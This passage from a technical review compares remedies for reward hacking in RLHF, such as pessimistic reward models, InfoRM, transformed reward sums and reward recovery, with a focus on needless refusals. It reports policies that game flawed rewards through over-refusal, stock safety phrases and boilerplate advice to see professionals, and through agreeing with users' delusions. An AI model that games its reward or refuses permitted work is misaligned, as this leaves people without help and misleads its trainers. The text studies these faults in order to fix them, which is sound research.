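A single reward model can also learn to be cautious. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, start with an ordinary reward model and fine-tune it against its own favourites. At each step, best-of-n sampling picks the response that the model currently scores highest, and training minimises

(score of the chosen response − score of a reference response) + weight × Bradley–Terry loss

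The first part lowers the scores of responses that the current model rates highest. The second stops the model from lowering scores that the comparisons support. The scores of overrated responses with no support in the data should therefore fall the most.

The team trained a 1-billion-parameter policy to summarise Reddit posts and had a larger model compare its summaries with human ones:

| Reward model | Win rate with a KL penalty | Win rate without one |
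|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Without a penalty, the policy trained on the pessimistic reward moved 114 nats from its starting point and still wrote good summaries, so distance alone doesn't ruin a policy. But it scored only 0.6 points higher than the policy trained on the ordinary reward with a penalty. Combining the pessimistic reward with the penalty worked worse than using either alone, presumably because together they ruled out good responses as well as bad ones.

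The advantage was clearer when the task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone, where the policy scored 98.3, compared with 91.8 for PPO with a penalty. Neither task involved refusals. The method also requires another round of reward-model training, with 64 sampled responses for each prompt.

### InfoRM

Miao and colleagues, whose ordinary reward model led to the refusal about feeding deer, also developed a replacement called InfoRM. It uses an information bottleneck to limit how much information about a response can affect its score. The model maps each prompt and response to a probability distribution over internal representations, with a mean and a spread, and scores a sample from it. Training minimises the Bradley–Terry loss plus a penalty for distributions that differ from a standard normal. Carrying more information makes the distributions more distinct from one another and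 raises the penalty, so the model should keep a feature only if it helps predict which response people chose.

Apologies would probably pass through this bottleneck, because they help predict people's choices in any data where the winning reply nearly always apologises.

The second part of the method penalises responses whose representations are unusual compared with those of the policy before reinforcement learning. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual a point is in each direction relative to the normal spread there:

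D = √( (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ) )

Here s is the response's representation, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the representations from the earlier policy. If those representations have a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.1 in another, a shift of half a unit counts as 0.5 in the first and 5 in the second. The policy then maximises its reward minus a multiple of D. Unlike the KL penalty, this allows the policy to use very different words from the earlier policy, as long as the reward model's representations of its responses stay close to the earlier ones.

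Miao and colleagues compared the resulting policies with ones trained on an ordinary reward model and a KL penalty. GPT-4 judged the replies, and the figures are wins and losses, with the rest ties:

| Policy | Helpfulness prompts, InfoRM alone | Harmlessness prompts, InfoRM alone | Harmlessness prompts, with the outlier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 64.4% / 9.9% | 34.9% / 28.4% | 42.8% / 16.1% |
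| Mistral 7B | 70.5% / 9.1% | 37.6% / 32.9% | 45.2% / 20.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62.1% / 14.7% | 29.7% / 37.8% | 33.9% / 27.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 63.1% / 12.1% | 25.1% / 27.3% | 42.1% / 18.8% |

InfoRM alone won easily on helpfulness but lost to the KL penalty on harmlessness for two of the four models. The team still saw some reward hacking on harmlessness late in training, which fits the concern about apologies. With the outlier penalty added, InfoRM won those two comparisons as well.

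The same distance can also be used to detect reward hacking during training. If the earlier policy's representations are roughly normally distributed, a standard statistical test gives the chance of a distance at least as large as the one observed. The team flags a response if that chance is below 1% and tracks the share of flagged responses during training. About 1% would be flagged even if nothing had changed. In the team's runs with an ordinary reward model, the share stayed low until hacking appeared, then rose sharply.

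The alarm works only with InfoRM's own representations. In an ordinary reward model's representations, some outliers were good responses. The alarm also compares responses with those the policy wrote before optimisation, so it could miss a needless refusal that resembles the policy's usual refusals from that stage.

### Making "both must be good" part of the reward

Adding a helpfulness score to a harmlessness score lets a very high mark on one make up for a bad mark on the other. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, change each score before adding:

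u = log σ(r − r_ref)

The reference score r_ref is the reward a good-enough response to the same prompt would get. Under the Bradley–Terry model, σ(r − r_ref) is the chance that people would prefer the response to that reference. The transformed reward is the logarithm of this chance, so it can approach but not exceed zero.

The transformation therefore shrinks the gains from improving responses that are already good. Suppose one response would beat the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%. With β at 1, training on the raw scores multiplies the odds of producing the better response rather than the other by about 10, while training on the transformed scores multiplies them by about 1.01. The reward model probably can't rank two such responses reliably, so shrinking the difference between their scores loses little useful information.

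Adding two logarithms is the same as multiplying the chances. If the judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness are independent for a given response, the product is the chance that it is good in both ways. In this invented example for the fireworks request, all scores are relative to their references:

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Sum of raw scores | Chance of both | Sum of transformed scores |
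|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard refusal | −2 | 5 | 3 | 0.12 × 0.99 = 0.12 | −2.13 |
| Partial answer | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.73 × 0.73 = 0.53 | −0.63 |
| Full answer | 5 | −3 | 2 | 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.05 | −3.06 |

The refusal has the higher raw sum because its harmlessness score is so high. After the transformation, the partial answer scores higher, and making the refusal even more harmless can't change that. Raising the refusal's harmlessness score from 5 to 8 adds 3 points to the raw sum but less than 0.01 to the transformed one. To raise the transformed sum further, the policy has to make the refusal more helpful.

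OpenAI's safe-completion reward also multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, but uses the product itself rather than its logarithm. Kim and Kumar's process rewards apply each score only to the part of the reply it measures, which addresses a different problem with combining scores.

A developer who sets a low reference for helpfulness will still train a policy to refuse. Lowering the helpfulness reference by 3 points in the example raises every helpfulness score by 3. The refusal's chance of being good in both ways is then 0.73 and the partial answer's is 0.72, so the refusal again scores higher.

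Wang, Nagpal and colleagues tested the method with small reward models trained on Anthropic's comparisons. Compared with the raw reward, it produced more responses that beat the earlier policy's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness, whether they used best-of-n sampling or PPO. The advantage was greatest at high KL divergence, where the raw reward led to over-optimisation.

They also measured boilerplate, because a policy trained on the raw harmlessness score began giving similar answers to different questions, often advising the user to see a therapist, doctor or lawyer. The transformation substantially reduced this. The team didn't report an over-refusal rate, and it used only helpfulness prompts when training for both goals together, so the test provides little evidence about harmful requests, such as those for bomb recipes.

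The method requires a moderate amount of extra computation. The team sampled 64 responses per prompt to learn what counted as a good score, then trained a model to predict this reference score for new prompts. Using zero as the reference for every prompt instead gave worse results than leaving the scores unchanged.

### Fresh comparisons and look-alike prompts

Collecting new comparisons as the policy changes should keep the reward model accurate on what the policy now writes. Gao and colleagues used their fitted curve to estimate the benefit. If the policy covers a distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the formula for reinforcement learning becomes

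R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Covering a distance d in k rounds instead of one raises the gold reward by βd log k. With α at 1 and β at 0.5, covering the distance to the single-round peak in four rounds would raise the gold reward at that distance from 1.36 to 3.24.

This is only a prediction, and it assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances from each round can be added together. It can't hold for many rounds, because quality would then increase without limit. The new data wouldn't reduce the loss from ordinary random error, which Gao and colleagues associate with α.

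Every round needs new labels. For refusals, those labels have to cover harmful requests, which Anthropic's weekly updates in 2022 left out. Raychev and colleagues found with online DPO that fresh responses aren't enough if the same flawed judge labels them.

Training on pairs of look-alike prompts addresses a more specific error, a preference for refusals regardless of the prompt. For example, "How do I kill a process?" and "How do I kill my neighbour?" can each be given a refusal and a direct answer. The answer should win for the first prompt and the refusal for the second. If a reward model always scores refusals 1 point higher, its Bradley–Terry loss is 1.31 on the first prompt and 0.31 on the second, a total of about 1.63. Scoring both replies equally gives a total of 1.39, so the general preference for refusals increases the loss. A model that tells the prompts apart and scores the correct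 reply 3 points higher each time has a total loss of 0.10.

Balance is essential to this argument, because a surplus of harmful prompts would make a general preference for refusals pay off again.

Over-refusal fell when Mu and colleagues added a refusal as the losing response to every harmless prompt, and when Lu and colleagues added harmless prompts that look harmful to their fine-tuning data. Both methods require writing and labelling the prompts. Neither team tracked refusals as optimisation continued, so we don't know whether such data delays over-optimisation or only gives the policy a better starting point.

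### Reading the exploit in a prompt

A developer can also look for the flaw before training a policy on the reward. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, leave the model's parameters alone and optimise its instructions:

1. A language model attempts a batch of tasks under some written instructions, and the reward scores its answers.
2. A stronger model reads the answers and scores, then rewrites the instructions to earn more.
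3. If the new instructions raise the reward on the same tasks, they join a pool for further rewriting.

After many rounds, the best instructions describe how to score well, including any exploit. The team tested this on three flawed rewards. One gave the model a higher score for agreeing with delusional ideas, but only if the user tended to trust AI. The optimised instructions usually stated the exploit openly. Policies trained by reinforcement learning on the same rewards mentioned it less consistently in their chains of thought.

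Another model then deleted the sentences that described the exploit. The proxy reward fell, the true reward rose and hacking became less common. Inspecting a reward this way takes much less compute than reinforcement learning, which needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many model calls to finish.

The job was easier in the tests than it would be in practice. The stronger model was told in most runs to look for exploits, and the model that edited the instructions knew which one to remove. In two of the three tasks, no instructions fully matched the reward that reinforcement learning achieved, so a developer who relied on instructions alone would lose some performance.

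One of Biddulph and Carroll's findings is closely related to refusals, although they didn't test refusals themselves. Their optimised instructions often told the model to refer sceptical users to mental health professionals, because one of the reward criteria was suggesting that users talk to a human. A developer who read that instruction before training could predict that the model would produce this boilerplate.

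However, the method could miss over-refusal if the model already refuses too often, because instructions need to mention a behaviour only if the model doesn't already do it often enough. In an early version of one task, the model rarely criticised its own answers whatever instructions it was given, so the optimised text didn't need to mention the exploit.

### Recovering the reward from the policy

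In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimate the reward a policy was trained on from the policy's responses. They train a scorer to pick out the trained policy's response from a set of five, where the other four come from the policy before reinforcement learning. To do this well, the scorer has to give high scores to whatever training made more common. Its ideal score is the reward that DPO assigns to a response, without the factor β. On five known reward models, the recovered scores ranked responses much as the original scores did (rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89).

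The team then splits each score into contributions from separate features and checks these on labelled examples of hacking. A feature is suspect if it adds far more to the score on those examples than it normally does. For excessive caution, the method found 19 suspect features in three groups: refusal templates, hedging and stock safety phrases. The team can then retrain the policy with those contributions removed or penalised.

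This study is unusual in comparing several remedies on over-refusal:

| Training | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| PPO on the proxy reward | 23.4% | 89.8% |
| With a KL penalty | 18.2% | 88.2% |
| With a length penalty | 16.8% | 89.0% |
| With InfoRM | 14.5% | 90.5% |
| Suspect features removed | 10.8% | 90.8% |
| Suspect features penalised | 8.2% | 91.2% |

The KL penalty reduced needless refusals but slightly increased compliance with harmful requests. The other remedies left safety within about 1.5 points of plain PPO. The result for the length penalty is surprising, because in Yao and colleagues' experiment a penalty on every word favoured short refusals. Here, the over-cautious replies may have been long lectures, like the one about deer.

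The comparison is uneven, however, because Beigi and colleagues gave labelled examples of the fault to their own method but not to the other remedies. They estimate that 100 to 500 examples are enough, but a developer has to know what the fault looks like to collect them. The table also leaves out the policy before reinforcement learning, so we can't tell how many of the remaining refusals came from the reward. And since the repair begins after training has finished, the developer has to pay for the flawed run as well.

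### The remedies compared

| Remedy | What it needs | Main tests | Over-refusal measured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | The starting policy and a well-chosen weight | Instructions, summaries, mathematics, safety prompts | Yes, by Beigi and colleagues |
| Early stopping | A gold measure or a warning signal | General instructions, rubric training | No |
| Gradient regularisation | A second gradient for each update | General instructions, mathematics | No |
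| Cautious ensemble | Several reward models with different errors | General instructions | No |
| Pessimistic reward model | More reward-model training, with 64 samples per prompt | Summaries, film reviews | No |
| InfoRM | A redesigned reward model | Helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, summaries | Yes, by Beigi and colleagues, without the outlier penalty |
| Log-sigmoid transformation | A reference score for each prompt | Helpfulness and harmlessness prompts | No, only advice to see a professional |
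| Fresh comparisons | New labels in every round | A prediction from fitted curves | No |
| Look-alike prompts | Balanced harmful and harmless prompts | Reward-model data, supervised fine-tuning | Yes, by Mu and colleagues and Lu and colleagues |
| Prompt optimisation | A strong model to rewrite instructions | Quiz questions, flattery, word puzzles | No |
| Reward recovery | 100 to 500 labelled examples of hacking | Safety prompts, long answers, gold-model scores | Yes |

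Rubric Dropout belongs with the remedies that change the reward, but its tests covered only medical and scientific questions.

The KL penalty and InfoRM's outlier penalty both discourage the model from moving away from its policy before reinforcement learning. This makes sense when that policy answers harmless questions normally, as it did in the deer case. But Lu and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning alone can produce a model that often refuses harmless requests resembling harmful ones. Staying close to such a policy means keeping many of its needless refusals. The developer would have to correct them before reinforcement learning, or accept a larger move away from the starting policy.
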